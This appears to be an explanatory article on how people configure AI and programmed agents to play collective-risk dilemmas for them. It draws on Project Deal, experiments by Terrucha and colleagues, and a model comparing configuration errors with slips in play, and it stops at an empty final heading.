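# Human oversight of machine-made strategic decisions: the gap between what people intend and what their AI agents do

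## Delegating a strategic decision to a machine: the steps, the terms and the game used to study them

A person delegates a strategic decision to a machine when they let software choose for them in a situation where other people, or their software, are choosing too. The person tells the software beforehand what to do or what to aim for, and it then bargains, trades, competes or pays into a common fund without further input. Whether the person is still in charge depends on how the software acts on those instructions.

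A recent example is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long market held among employees of its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed the volunteers. According to NDTV, 69 employees took part, and Claude asked what they wanted to sell and at what price, what they wanted to buy, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a custom system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before a task begins) for their agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted advertisements, haggled with one another and closed 186 deals. Afterwards the employees brought in the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. In a second experiment, which Anthropic published in late September 2026 according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 employees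 in six offices swapped books through their agents.

The employee in this market is the *principal*, the person who configures or chooses an agent to act for them. The agent is the *delegate*. Its choices are *strategic decisions* because their results depend on what other decision-makers, human or machine, choose. For example, whether a high asking price for a snowboard is a good move depends on what the other agents will pay. *Configuration* is whatever the principal fixes in advance. In Project Deal that was a written prompt, but it can also be a table of rules, a ready-made agent picked from a list, a goal, a set of examples, or a reward function, which is a formula that scores a learning system's results.

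### From intention to outcome

A principal who delegates a decision starts with an intended behaviour, which is what the delegate should do in the situations that could arise. The principal expresses this intention in a configuration, and the delegate acts on it. The delegate's executed behaviour is what it did in the situations that did arise. The outcome results from that behaviour and everyone else's.

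Each step can go wrong in its own way. A *configuration error* is a setting or instruction that does not express what the principal intended. An *execution error* is a move that departs from the chosen strategy. The term *implementation error* covers both. In an *unforeseen interaction*, neither error occurs, but the result is bad because the principal did not foresee how the delegate's behaviour would combine with other people's choices.

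In the game, four players with 40 units each contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round to a common account, which must hold 80 units after ten rounds. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a player who always contributes 2 to sort the possible mistakes in a mathematical model of a very similar game. An agent's program in this model has four entries, which set its contribution in the first round and its contribution after the others gave 0, 2 or 4 in the previous round. If a principal wants an agent that always contributes 2, all four entries should be 2.

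If the principal mistakenly types 4 into the entry for "others paid 2" and the other three players pay 2 in every round, the agent opens with 2 and then pays 4 nine times, for a total of 38 units instead of 20. The same mistake in the entry for "others paid 4" has no effect in this group, because that situation never comes up. A principal who picks a ready-made agent can also make a configuration error, for instance by choosing a reciprocal agent instead of the always-2 agent. The reciprocal agent opens with 2 and then matches what the others paid, so it behaves exactly like the always-2 agent while the others pay 2 but stops paying if they stop.

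A person who plays the game directly has no program to get wrong but may still make an execution error, such as pressing 4 or 0 in round six while meaning to press 2. That slip affects one round, plus whatever the others do in response, whereas a wrong entry in a program takes effect every time its situation recurs. The 2024 model assumes that delegates never make execution errors. This is reasonable for a table of rules but much less so for a language model, which can depart from its prompt.

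Now suppose the program is right and the agent follows it. Two of the other agents also pay 2 in every round. The fourth principal is cautious and has set up an agent that pays 0 in the first round and then matches the average of the others. The account receives 6 units in the first round and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 78. The group misses its target by 2 units, even though all four agents did what their principals told them.

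So an outcome is weak evidence of whether the principal made an error. A principal can make a configuration error and never learn of it because the agent never used the faulty entry, and can configure everything correctly and still lose. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the principal intended, what the program contained and what the agent did. This matters for *meaningful human control*, the requirement that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it and is responsible for it.

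### The collective-risk dilemma

The game in the example is the *collective-risk dilemma*, in which a group must jointly pay a target sum over several rounds, or its members risk losing what they kept. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game to test whether people will reach a collective target when each of them suffers if the group misses it.

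The most detailed experiment with delegates is reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). Groups of four, with 40 units per member, had ten rounds to collect 80 units in a shared account. In some groups, each member could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round; in others, any whole number from 0 to 4. Contributions were not refunded. If the account reached 80, members kept whatever they had left, and if it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing it.

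If the account holds *S* at the end, the average member has paid *S*/4 and has 40 − *S*/4 left. This remainder is the average payoff if *S* is at least 80, and the expected payoff is half of it if *S* is below 80.

If all four give 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each has 40 left and an even chance of losing it, so each expects 20. If the group stops at 78, the average member has given 19.5, has 20.5 left, and expects 10.25. The near miss is by far the worst of these outcomes, because the group has given almost the full amount required and still faces the gamble. In the example above, the three principals whose agents always gave 2 each expect 10 units. The cautious principal, whose agent left the group 2 units short, expects 11.

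Falling just short of the target is therefore much worse than slightly overshooting it. A group that ends at 82 wastes half a unit per person, while a group that ends at 78 loses almost ten per person in expectation. A group would have to overshoot to 119 to lose as much.

The players' interests also conflict, because each would like the others to give more. If a player's three partners give 68 in total, the player needs to add only 12 and keeps 28. If the partners give exactly 20 each, the player can add the missing 20 and keep 20 for certain, or give nothing and keep 20 on average. The expected values are equal, so the choice depends on the player's attitude to risk.

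An earlier experiment by Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used groups of six, a target of 120 units and a 90% risk. The fair share is still 20 units per person, or 2 per round, but the alternatives to contributing it are quite different.

| What the group does | Average payoff with four players, target 80, 50% risk | Average payoff with six players, target 120, 90% risk |
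|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 20 | 20 for certain | 20 for certain |
| Nobody gives | 20 expected | 4 expected |
| The group stops 2 units short | 10.25 expected | about 2 expected |

At a 90% risk of loss, giving up is a bad plan, and the players' problem is mostly one of coordinating their efforts. Terrucha and colleagues chose 50% because reaching the target and jointly taking the gamble then have the same expected payoff, which lets them ask whether a group failed to coordinate or never meant to try. However, this makes errors harder to identify, because researchers can't tell from the total alone whether an account ended at 30 because the principals made mistakes or because they preferred the gamble. The researchers also reduced the group size because participants in online experiments drop out, and smaller groups are easier to keep complete.

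*Accuracy* is how close results lie to the target on average, and *precision* is how little they scatter. If half of all four-player groups finish at 60 and half at 100, their average is exactly 80, so they are perfectly accurate, yet half of them fail and the expected payoff is 13.75 per player. Groups that all finish at 84 are less accurate but far more precise, and every member keeps 19. Precision helps only if groups reach the target, since groups that all finish at 78 are also very precise but all fail.

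### Deciding before the game starts

In the 2025 experiment, principals with a delegate configured it by filling in a table. They entered an opening contribution and a set of replies, called Strategy 1, to each possible average contribution of the others in the previous round, rounded to the nearest permitted amount. They also entered a second set of replies, Strategy 2, and the account total, between 0 and 120, at which it would replace Strategy 1. A player who could contribute 0, 2 or 4 filled in eight entries, and a player with five permitted amounts filled in twelve.

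The 2022 experiment used two simpler forms of delegation. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three of these always paid the same amount, one reciprocated, and one compensated, meaning that it stopped paying when the others paid a lot. Other participants customised an agent through five settings. These were an opening contribution, a threshold for what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round, and the contributions to make when those payments were above, at or below that threshold.

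All of these forms involve *commitment*, which means fixing a strategy before play and not changing it during play. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe owners as "out of the loop" once they have decided. Participants who had picked a ready-made agent could watch all the agents' choices in every round but had no further decisions to make. The argument for commitment is that people choose the agent with the collective goal in mind, before they have seen anyone behave selfishly, and the agent then follows that plan. This removes the temptation to deviate and prevents a principal who feels betrayed from retaliating partway through the game.

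The same property prevents last-minute corrections. In the group that ended at 78, the account held 70 after nine rounds. A person playing directly would have seen the shortfall and could have closed it by paying 4 instead of 2. The 2025 table has entries for the others' last payments and the account total, but not for the round number, so a principal could not have written "pay 2, and make up any small shortfall at the end".

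In presenting their 2024 model, Terrucha and colleagues argue that interrupting a delegate during this game would make little sense, because one can judge the outcome only when the game is over. That seems too strong, since with 70 in the account, one round left and four agents paying 2, anyone who knows the programs can foresee the failure. The game is, however, a good model of a delegate whose principal is not allowed to step in. Commercial agents may turn out to be less rigid. Clubic, citing a Financial Times report with unnamed sources, writes that Anthropic is trying to decide when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation.

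Filling in a table of this kind is older than software delegates. Experimental economists use the term *strategy method* for asking people in advance what they would do in each possible situation, then applying their answer for the situation that occurs. Brandts and Charness (2011) recount in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* that Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1967 in a more demanding form, in which subjects learned the game by playing it, then wrote a complete strategy that they could later revise. The simpler version is now common. In *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, for example, subjects fill in 21 cells, one for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the rest of their group. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, subjects submitted their strategies as simple computer programs that then played the game for them,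 which makes the strategy method hard to distinguish from delegation to a programmed agent.

The great advantage of the strategy method is that it yields answers for situations that rarely occur. Brandts and Charness give the example of a game where only five of 66 first movers passed the decision on to their partner. The strategy method produced 66 replies, where direct play would have produced five. The standing objection is that hypothetical choices are "cold", and that people who have to consider every possible situation think about each one differently than they would in the heat of play.

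The evidence on whether deciding beforehand changes people's choices is mixed but fairly reassuring. Of the 29 comparisons with direct play that Brandts and Charness collected, sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Punishment is the clearest exception. In an experiment of their own, when a partner had deceived subjects and then made the unfavourable choice, those who could react on the spot punished the partner 56% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had to decide beforehand.

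Answering in advance, known as the strategy method, may even reduce people's mistakes. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants, found that the method barely changed people's willingness to reward cooperation and reject unfair offers. They rewarded defection and rejected fair offers less often, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in mistakes. This is plausible, as few people have a reason to refuse a fair offer. But these games required only one either-or reply, and someone writing a table for ten rounds against three other players has many more chances to make a mistake.

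Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier work by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through programmed agents. The results were the same when participants simply stated in advance their choice for every possible scenario, with no mention of an agent. At least part of the apparent effect of delegating to a machine may therefore come from having to decide early.

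## What happens when people program an agent to play for them

In a 2025 experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, groups that delegated to agents contributed more than people who played for themselves when players had three possible contributions to choose from, but they did not reach the target more often. With five possible contributions, they reached it far less often. The researchers had predicted that delegating groups would contribute more and succeed more often, as would be expected if delegation helps because people pick an agent before anyone has behaved selfishly.

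The researchers recruited 460 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and formed 115 groups of four. Every member programmed an agent in 71 of the groups, while members of the other 44 chose their own contribution each round. Some groups of each kind had three possible contributions per round, and the rest had five. Each unit a player kept was worth 10 pence, so someone who contributed the fair share and whose group reached the target earned £2.

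After the tenth round, the researchers announced a second game with the same partners. They had kept it secret because people who expect to meet again may use the first game to reward or threaten one another. Before the second game, all players saw what each member of their group had earned. Principals who had delegated also saw one another's programs and could rewrite their own.

### Filling in the table

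A principal with three possible contributions might have filled in the configuration table like this:

| Setting | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Opening contribution | 2 | Pays 2 in the first round |
| Strategy 1: replies if the others paid 0, 2 or 4 on average | 4, 2, 2 | Pays 4 after a round in which the others paid almost nothing, and 2 otherwise |
| Switching value | 80 | Changes to Strategy 2 once the account holds 80 |
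| Strategy 2: replies if the others paid 0, 2 or 4 on average | 0, 0, 0 | Stops paying |

Not counting the switching value, these eight settings allow 2,187 combinations, and the twelve settings for players with five choices allow about 49 million.

The example uses the switch to stop paying once the target is safe, since the game runs for all ten rounds even if the account reaches 80 early.

### Higher contributions without more success

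With three choices, the delegating groups collected 91.78 units on average in the first game and 79.85 in the second. Groups playing directly collected significantly less in both games, and many ended the second far below 80. With five choices, delegating and direct groups did not collect significantly different amounts.

Success rates followed a different pattern. Terrucha and colleagues report that 91% of direct groups with five choices reached the target, compared with around half of the delegating groups. They also report totals for both menus together. Combining these figures with the number of groups in each condition gives approximate counts for the first game:

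| Condition | Groups | Reached 80 in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates, three choices | 27 | about 20 |
| Direct play, three choices | 22 | 17 |
| Delegates, five choices | 44 | about 22 |
| Direct play, five choices | 22 | 20 |
| All delegates | 71 | 42 |
| All direct play | 44 | 37 |

Overall success rates were 59% for delegates and 84% for direct play, but almost the whole gap comes from the groups with five choices. With three choices there was no significant difference. Delegates succeeded less often with five choices than with three, but the drop was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the longer table, with twelve settings instead of eight, led to more errors. Direct players did somewhat better with five choices. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that a selfish player with more choices can pay 1 instead of 0, which provokes the others less.

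Delegating groups with five choices collected about as much as direct groups but still failed half the time, because their totals varied widely. Some groups paid much more than they needed to, while others fell short. In the second game, delegating groups with three choices averaged almost exactly the target, which is what the paper's title means by "accurately". But an average on target still leaves many groups short if the totals vary. Suppose the totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 units (an invented figure). About 78% of groups would reach the target of 80 if the average were 91.78, but only about half would if it were 79.85. Because a near miss costs so much more than a small excess, principals who can't reduce the variation should aim above the target.

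Some of the excess in the first game came from agents that kept paying after their group had reached the target of 80. If all four agents in a group with three choices stop paying once the account holds 80, the group can't finish above 94, because the account holds at most 78 before the last round of payments and four agents can add at most 16. The delegating groups averaged 91.78 even though roughly a quarter of them finished below 80, so the successful groups must have averaged more than 94. The extra payments are probably the clearest sign of configuration errors in the experiment, since they helped nobody and principals could easily have prevented them with the table.

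Delegating groups were also more unequal. Terrucha and colleagues found that members' remaining money varied more within these groups than within groups of direct players, in both games and whichever menu the delegates had. Yet individual delegates contributed money in more of the rounds than direct players did.

### Conditional programs that looked fixed

Terrucha and colleagues clustered the 920 ten-round records of play, one per person per game, and found four types of behaviour. Low, fair and high contributors paid a roughly steady amount below, at or above 2 units per round. Early contributors paid more than 2 at first and less than 2 later. Fair contributors were the most common type overall. High contributors were more common among delegates, and early contributors among people who played directly.

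The direct players' precision probably comes partly from contributing early. A person can contribute a lot while the outcome is uncertain, then less once the account is on course. An agent can do something similar if its principal sets a generous first strategy, a less generous second one and a sensible value for switching between them. The few agents that contributed early had, on average, programs of this kind.

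Almost all the other agents seemed to pay a fixed amount regardless of what others did, but very few were programmed to. Of the 284 principals who delegated, only 32 entered the same reply throughout Strategy 1, and only 16 of those did so in Strategy 2 as well. The other 94% of agents would have changed their contributions in some circumstances, but those circumstances rarely arose.

Suppose two agents open with 4 and reply with 4 when the others paid 2 on average, while the other two open with 0 and reply with 0 in the same situation. Each high-paying agent's partners paid 4, 0 and 0, an average of 1.33, which the program rounds to 2. Each low-paying agent's partners paid 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67, which also rounds to 2. So the two high-paying agents pay 4 in every round and the two low-paying agents pay nothing. The group collects exactly 80 units, and two principals keep all 40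 of their units while the other two keep none.

An observer would see two generous agents and two free riders, but each agent has used only its opening move and one reply. The low-paying agents may well be programmed to pay 4 if everyone else pays nothing. Terrucha and colleagues found that the agents' programs matched their observed behaviour mainly in the middle replies. When the others paid 0 or 4, many programs specified a quite different contribution from the one the agent had been making.

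This limits what anyone can learn by watching an agent. Thousands of different tables could produce the same ten rounds of steady payments, so an agent that looked harmless in one group could behave very differently in another. A principal who wants to know how the agent would respond to free riders has to read the program or test it against them.

### Reprogramming after the first game

People who had delegated changed their contributions more between the games than people who had played directly. They contributed more if their group had failed and less if it had succeeded. Direct players contributed less on average in the second game whether or not their group had succeeded.

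Among groups that delegated, the result of the first game made no significant difference to how they did in the second. But groups that played directly and failed the first game contributed much less in the second and were more likely to fail again. Terrucha and colleagues suspect that direct players who felt betrayed held grudges and gave up on the common goal, while people who had delegated stayed calm and corrected their agents.

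The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because the claim that failure leads direct players to give up is based on only the seven direct groups that failed the first game.

The delegates' corrections may have a more mundane explanation, regression to the mean. Suppose every principal learned nothing from the first game and filled in a new table at random for the second. The groups that failed would mostly be those that happened to have low-paying agents, so their members' next programs would tend to pay more, and members of successful groups would tend to pay less for the same reason. The first result would also not predict the second. Regression to the mean would therefore produce all the patterns that the researchers found among delegates. It would also be stronger for delegates than for direct players, because delegates' contributions varied more in the first game.

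Random changes could not explain why average contributions fell from 91.78 to 79.85 in the delegating groups with three choices. Those principals probably learned that they had been contributing too much. Direct players also cut their contributions, though, so this is not unique to delegation. The researchers have published their data, and comparing the two tables each person filled in, entry by entry, could show whether people fixed the settings that had caused problems.

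Delegates may also have been more forgiving because they had seen one another's programs and could tell whether a low contributor's agent would have contributed more in another group. Terrucha and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future work, that seeing the programs makes people less inclined to punish. Their experiment can't test this, because it had no condition in which delegates reprogrammed their agents without seeing the other programs.

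### Did the groups fail by mistake?

Terrucha and colleagues conclude that delegating groups' failures were the "fruit of mistake, rather than intention". Their argument is good. People who want to take the gamble should pay nothing, so groups that narrowly missed the target were probably trying to reach it.

However, members of a group can intend different things. If two principals prefer the gamble and the other two want to reach the target, their agents might collect 40 units, and the group will fail partly because two of its members chose to gamble. At a 50% risk, that is a reasonable choice. After the games, the researchers asked participants about their preferences, expectations and satisfaction, but they did not record what each person wanted the agent to do in each situation. They inferred it from the programs and the results.

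The word "mistake" covers both configuration errors and unforeseen interactions. Terrucha and colleagues say they tested participants' understanding to make sure everyone knew how to configure an agent in their own best interests. If the test worked, most of the failures must have come from unforeseen interactions. But a test of the instructions can't show that people foresaw how four programs would interact over ten rounds. At least some principals also apparently failed to stop their agents from paying after the target was safe.

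A third possibility is that the principal wanted something that the table could not express. Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that a usable delegation device has to restrict the number of settings. The switching value helps only a little. The group that ended at 78 because one agent paid nothing in the first round had 70 in its account after nine rounds. If one of the other principals had set the switch at 70 and filled Strategy 2 with 4s, that principal's agent would have paid 4 in the last round and the group would have finished at exactly 80. But the principal would have had to guess the shortfall before the game. In a group where everyone pays 2 from the start, the account holds 72 after nine rounds, and the same program wastes 2 units.

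Only direct players could change their plans during the game, so they may have begun with plans just as poor as the average agent's program and still reached the target. The delegates' lower precision may therefore show only how much direct players rely on adjusting, and is not evidence that people plan worse when they program. In the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's announcement, *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially*, Tom Lenaerts, who led the experiment, likewise blames the delegates' poor handling of unexpected circumstances and last-minute decisions. He adds that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they configure their agents.

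Researchers could test this better by asking principals, before they see the table, what their agent should pay in a dozen described situations, then comparing the answers with the program and the agent's moves. Without a record of what principals intended, mistakes plausibly explain the near misses, but applying that explanation to the groups that fell far short is little more than a guess.

### The 2022 experiment, in which delegation seemed to help

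Fernández Domingos and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result three years earlier. In their six-player game with a 90% risk, 13 of 15 groups with ready-made agents reached the target, as did seven of eight groups that customised their agents. Eight of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves reached it.

The apparently large difference comes from a small experiment. In total, the delegating groups succeeded 20 times out of 23, compared with eight out of 12 for the groups that played directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare such counts, gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a gap this large would not be unusual if delegation had no effect. The direct groups also came from an earlier experiment, and the pandemic stopped the researchers from running more sessions with customised agents. The 2025 finding that delegates with five choices do worse than direct players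 rests on considerably stronger evidence than the 2022 finding that delegates do better.

The agents that participants chose are perhaps more informative than the success rates. The researchers used a model of direct players' behaviour to predict which ready-made agents people would choose. More people than predicted picked the agent that always paid 4 or the one that reciprocated, and fewer picked the one that never paid. Among the 48 people who customised an agent, about 31% made one that always paid 2, and 8% made one that never paid. Around 41% made agents that compensated by paying more when the others paid little.

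A group can miss a common target if every agent is programmed to compensate for low payments by the others. For example, six agents could each pay 2 in the first round, then pay 4 whenever the other five together paid less than 10 in the previous round, and otherwise pay nothing. Each agent's partners pay exactly 10 in the first round, so nobody pays in the second. All six then pay 4 in the third round, nothing in the fourth, and so on. The group finishes with 108 units and misses the target of 120. If one setting in each program were changed so that the agents also paid 4 when the others had paid exactly 10, the group would still alternate between 0 and 24 units per round, but the first 24 would come in the second round and the total would reach 132. Neither program seems careless, and it's hard to tell which one works without playing out the rounds. The real groups mixed different kinds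 of agents, and all but one group reached the target.

In another condition, Fernández Domingos and colleagues took agents from successful customised groups and placed three of them in each of 16 new groups with three people. Eleven of the new groups succeeded, about the same rate as for people alone, so the agents' earlier success did not simply carry over. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

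Terrucha and colleagues offer several reasons why delegation looked better in 2022. Six people have more trouble coordinating than four, and coordination may be easier for an agent that responds to the group's total than for a person watching five individuals. All players in 2022 had only three choices, which leads to more payments of zero and so more resentment in direct play. The 90% risk may also have provoked stronger emotions when someone behaved selfishly.

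The number of choices probably matters, because the 2025 groups with the same three choices showed no gap in success. Delegation was a disadvantage only with five choices, where direct players did unusually well, with a 91% success rate that Terrucha and colleagues found surprising. The two experiments mostly suggest that the value of an agent depends on how well people would have managed without one. Neither experiment varied group size or risk on its own, so we can't tell which of the other differences matters.

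Payoffs were more unequal under delegation in 2022 too, and most participants in both delegation conditions said they would rather play for themselves next time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, suggests that inequality may explain this preference. Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute it to a reluctance to give up control. Their explanation better fits the fact that people who had customised their agents were more willing to delegate again than people who had picked ready-made ones.

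### Whether delegating changes what people want

The assumption so far has been that people have an intention before they write the program. One way to check this is to ask people for a strategy, have them play the same game themselves, and compare the two. Several studies in Brandts and Charness's survey did this, and the two usually matched closely. In one public-goods experiment, most people stayed within 2 tokens of the contributions in their own strategy tables in at least seven of ten periods. In an experiment on searching for the best price, the decisions people made themselves matched their strategies 92% of the time.

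Advice can weaken the match between the strategy people submit and the choices they make themselves. In a game about cooperation between generations, three of 31 choices contradicted the strategy that the person had submitted. When the researchers recommended a strategy that punishes any failure to cooperate, eight of 30 choices did. Typically, these people had adopted the recommended strategy but then cooperated when it called for punishment, whereas an agent would have punished. Accepting a ready-made rule that sounds good without really wanting it applied is a natural configuration error.

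In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger object to treating advance strategies and direct play as equivalent. The two are equivalent if players care only about the money, but people also care about other things, and a decision about one situation can affect how they feel about another. Someone who has to write down a reply to betrayal may see the whole game differently from someone who is never betrayed. On this view, writing down choices in advance can change which choices people prefer.

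Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe similar results from experiments by de Melo and colleagues. People who programmed an agent cooperated more in a social dilemma than people who played in person, apparently because programming made them think about long-term consequences. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people also behaved more fairly through a machine because they rely more on social norms when writing a program. If so, the fairer agent does what its principal wanted when writing the program, even though the same person would have acted differently while playing.

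The change is sometimes for the worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which delegating to AI made people more willing to ask for dishonest results.

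RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports early results, presented in a conference talk, from a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis designed for 3,200 participants. Delegation made people more generous in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much to give to another, but less cooperative in the three games that involve strategic decisions, where the result depends on both players' choices. People were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money.

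This makes it hard to judge an agent by whether it did what its principal would have done in person. A principal may want the agent to be tougher or kinder than they would be themselves. An agent that pays 4 units where its principal would have paid 2 may be misconfigured, or it may be working as the principal intended.

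## A model of how configuration errors compare with slips in play

People also make mistakes when they play for themselves, so a misconfigured agent isn't necessarily worse than no agent. Terrucha and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake in a 2024 model. Everyone in the model is equally error-prone, and the only difference is that people who delegate make their errors before the game, while people who play directly make them during it. In the model, groups that delegate do better as long as errors are fairly rare. This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment that largely the same team published a year later.

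### Three errors and five strategies

The model uses the six-player game from the 2022 experiment, with its target of 120 and 90% risk. Every player intends to follow one of five strategies, the same five that the ready-made agents followed in that experiment:

| Strategy | Opening payment | If the others paid 0 | If the others paid 2 | If the others paid 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
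| Always-2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always-4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Compensatory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All players stop paying once the account reaches the target.

How often players fail to do what they intended depends on an error rate, ε. A person playing directly makes an execution error in each round with probability ε. A person programming an agent gets each of its four settings wrong with probability ε. Terrucha and colleagues call this mistake a *program error*. A person choosing among five ready-made agents, one for each strategy, makes a *delegate error* by picking a wrong one, also with probability ε. Program errors and delegate errors are both configuration errors.

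### How successful strategies spread

The model follows a population of 100 people who play in groups of six and sometimes imitate one another. A strategy's *fitness* is the average payoff it earns across all the groups that could form. A player A with fitness *f*(A) looks at a randomly chosen player B and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*(B) − *f*(A))))

The number β sets how much payoffs matter. At zero, people copy at random, and at high values they almost always copy whoever earns more. Terrucha and colleagues use 0.05, so a player who earns 4 units and meets one who earns 20 switches with a probability of 69%. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025) uses a value of 1, which the paper describes as consistent with experiments on people and which would make the switch practically certain. Other values of β change the results of the 2024 model but not the general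 pattern. Players copy the strategy that B intended, without B's errors.

Very occasionally, someone tries a strategy at random. The model assumes that this happens so rarely that the new strategy has either taken over or died out before the next one appears. The population therefore spends nearly all its time in a state where everyone intends the same thing, and one only has to work out what share of the time, σ, it spends with each strategy in the long run. Simulated games give the probability η that six players who share a strategy reach the target, and the total *C* that they pay on average. The overall results are then weighted averages over the five strategies:

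success rate = Σ σᵢηᵢ

average contribution = Σ σᵢ*C*ᵢ

Without errors, the population spends about a third of its time in each of the always-2, reciprocal and compensatory strategies. These three behave identically when grouped together, because everyone pays 2 in every round, and their groups always succeed.

At a 90% risk, the selfish strategy usually loses out to the fair ones when people imitate whoever earns the most. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that whoever pays less than the rest of the group expects to earn more than the others, whether or not the group succeeds. But a group with one always-0 player and five who pay 2 collects only 100, so it fails. The selfish player then expects 4 units and the partners 2 each, while fair players whose groups succeed have 20.

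### Where delegation stops being better

Every kind of error lowers the success rate, but small error rates hurt direct play the most. As the error rate rises, direct play eventually catches up with both forms of delegation:

| Result in the model | Self-programmed agents | Ready-made agents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups succeed more often than in direct play up to an error rate of about | 0.16 | 0.45 |
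| Groups contribute more than in direct play up to about | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Most people delegate, if they have the choice, up to about | 0.09 | 0.38 |

At an error rate of 0.3, for example, groups with ready-made agents contribute less than groups of direct players but reach the target more often. Contributions are therefore a poor measure of whether delegation works, since any money paid in by a group that misses the target is wasted.

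Terrucha and colleagues trace the crossing points largely to the always-0 strategy. In direct play, this strategy becomes much more common as soon as slips are possible, but never the most common. It spreads more slowly when people delegate, but overtakes the fair strategies at an error rate of about 0.18 with self-programmed agents and about 0.3 with ready-made ones.

### Why slips do more damage than wrong settings

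A calculation that is not in the paper shows why direct play suffers so early. At an error rate of 10%, the probability that at least one of four settings is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The probability that a person slips at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

This comparison is a little unfair to direct play, because a slip affects one round while a wrong setting applies whenever its situation arises. Suppose everyone intends to play always-2. The opening setting applies in one round and the reply to "others paid 2" applies in the other nine, so the expected number of wrong payments is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. This is the same as in direct play, where it is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Delegating therefore leaves the average number of wrong payments unchanged but concentrates them in fewer people, since only 19% of the agents have a mistake in either of the two settings that are used. The other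 two settings may also be wrong, but nobody will notice while the rest of the group pays about 2.

Concentrating the errors helps because a group that aims for exactly 120 has no margin. Six direct players make sixty payments between them, and any net shortfall ruins the result. With self-programmed agents, only twelve settings matter, and with ready-made agents, only six choices do. Half of the wrong choices are also harmless, since a reciprocal or compensatory agent pays 2 in this company anyway. If a wrong payment or setting is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a wrong choice of agent is equally likely to be any of the other four, the chances of success for a group that intends to play always-2 are roughly as follows:

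| Error rate | Direct play | Self-programmed agents | Ready-made agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 58% | 67% | 88% |

These figures leave out imitation, but they suggest why selfishness spreads so quickly in the direct-play population. When their groups fail by accident, fair players earn less, so their lead over the always-0 strategy shrinks.

Groups of language models can also fail because they leave no margin for error. Huynh and colleagues had groups of six agents play this game and found that groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid 2, never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, replaced one of the six agents, only 11 of 30 groups reached the target. Groups of models that tended to pay more than their share could still reach it despite the missed payment.

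### The trembling hand

Game theorists have long asked how players should plan if they might make mistakes. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Reinhard Selten tried to rule out plans that look sensible only because nobody ever reaches the situations where they would be foolish. He assumed that every player has a tiny chance of making an unintended choice, so that any situation could arise, and kept only the plans that still made sense. This idea became known as the *trembling hand*.

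Terrucha and colleagues compare their errors to such trembles. A slip in direct play is a tremble in one move, while choosing the wrong ready-made agent is a tremble over an entire strategy. The comparison is most useful for wrong settings that stay unused while everyone pays 2 and take effect only if others start paying a different amount, perhaps because of mistakes in their own programs. However, Selten's trembles are vanishingly rare and are used to separate good plans from bad ones, whereas the 2024 model allows error rates of up to 50% and is used to study the damage they cause.

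### When people can choose whether to delegate

In another version of the model, players choose one of five strategies and whether to delegate it, which gives ten combinations. The delegation rate is the share of time that the population spends using delegated strategies. Without errors, delegating and playing directly are equally good. With rare errors, delegation becomes more common, and it remains the majority choice up to the error rates given above.

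When people must program their own agents and often make errors, populations where delegation is optional succeed more often than populations where everyone must delegate. This makes sense, because players can return to direct play when programming works badly for them. With ready-made agents, making delegation optional has little effect on success.

The model therefore predicts that ready-made agents will be more popular than programmable ones. Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the 2022 experiment tended to favour the opposite, since those who had customised an agent were more willing to delegate again. The model's players care only about their payoffs, so it does not represent people who would accept a somewhat lower payoff for more say over the agent.

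### The conflict with the 2025 experiment

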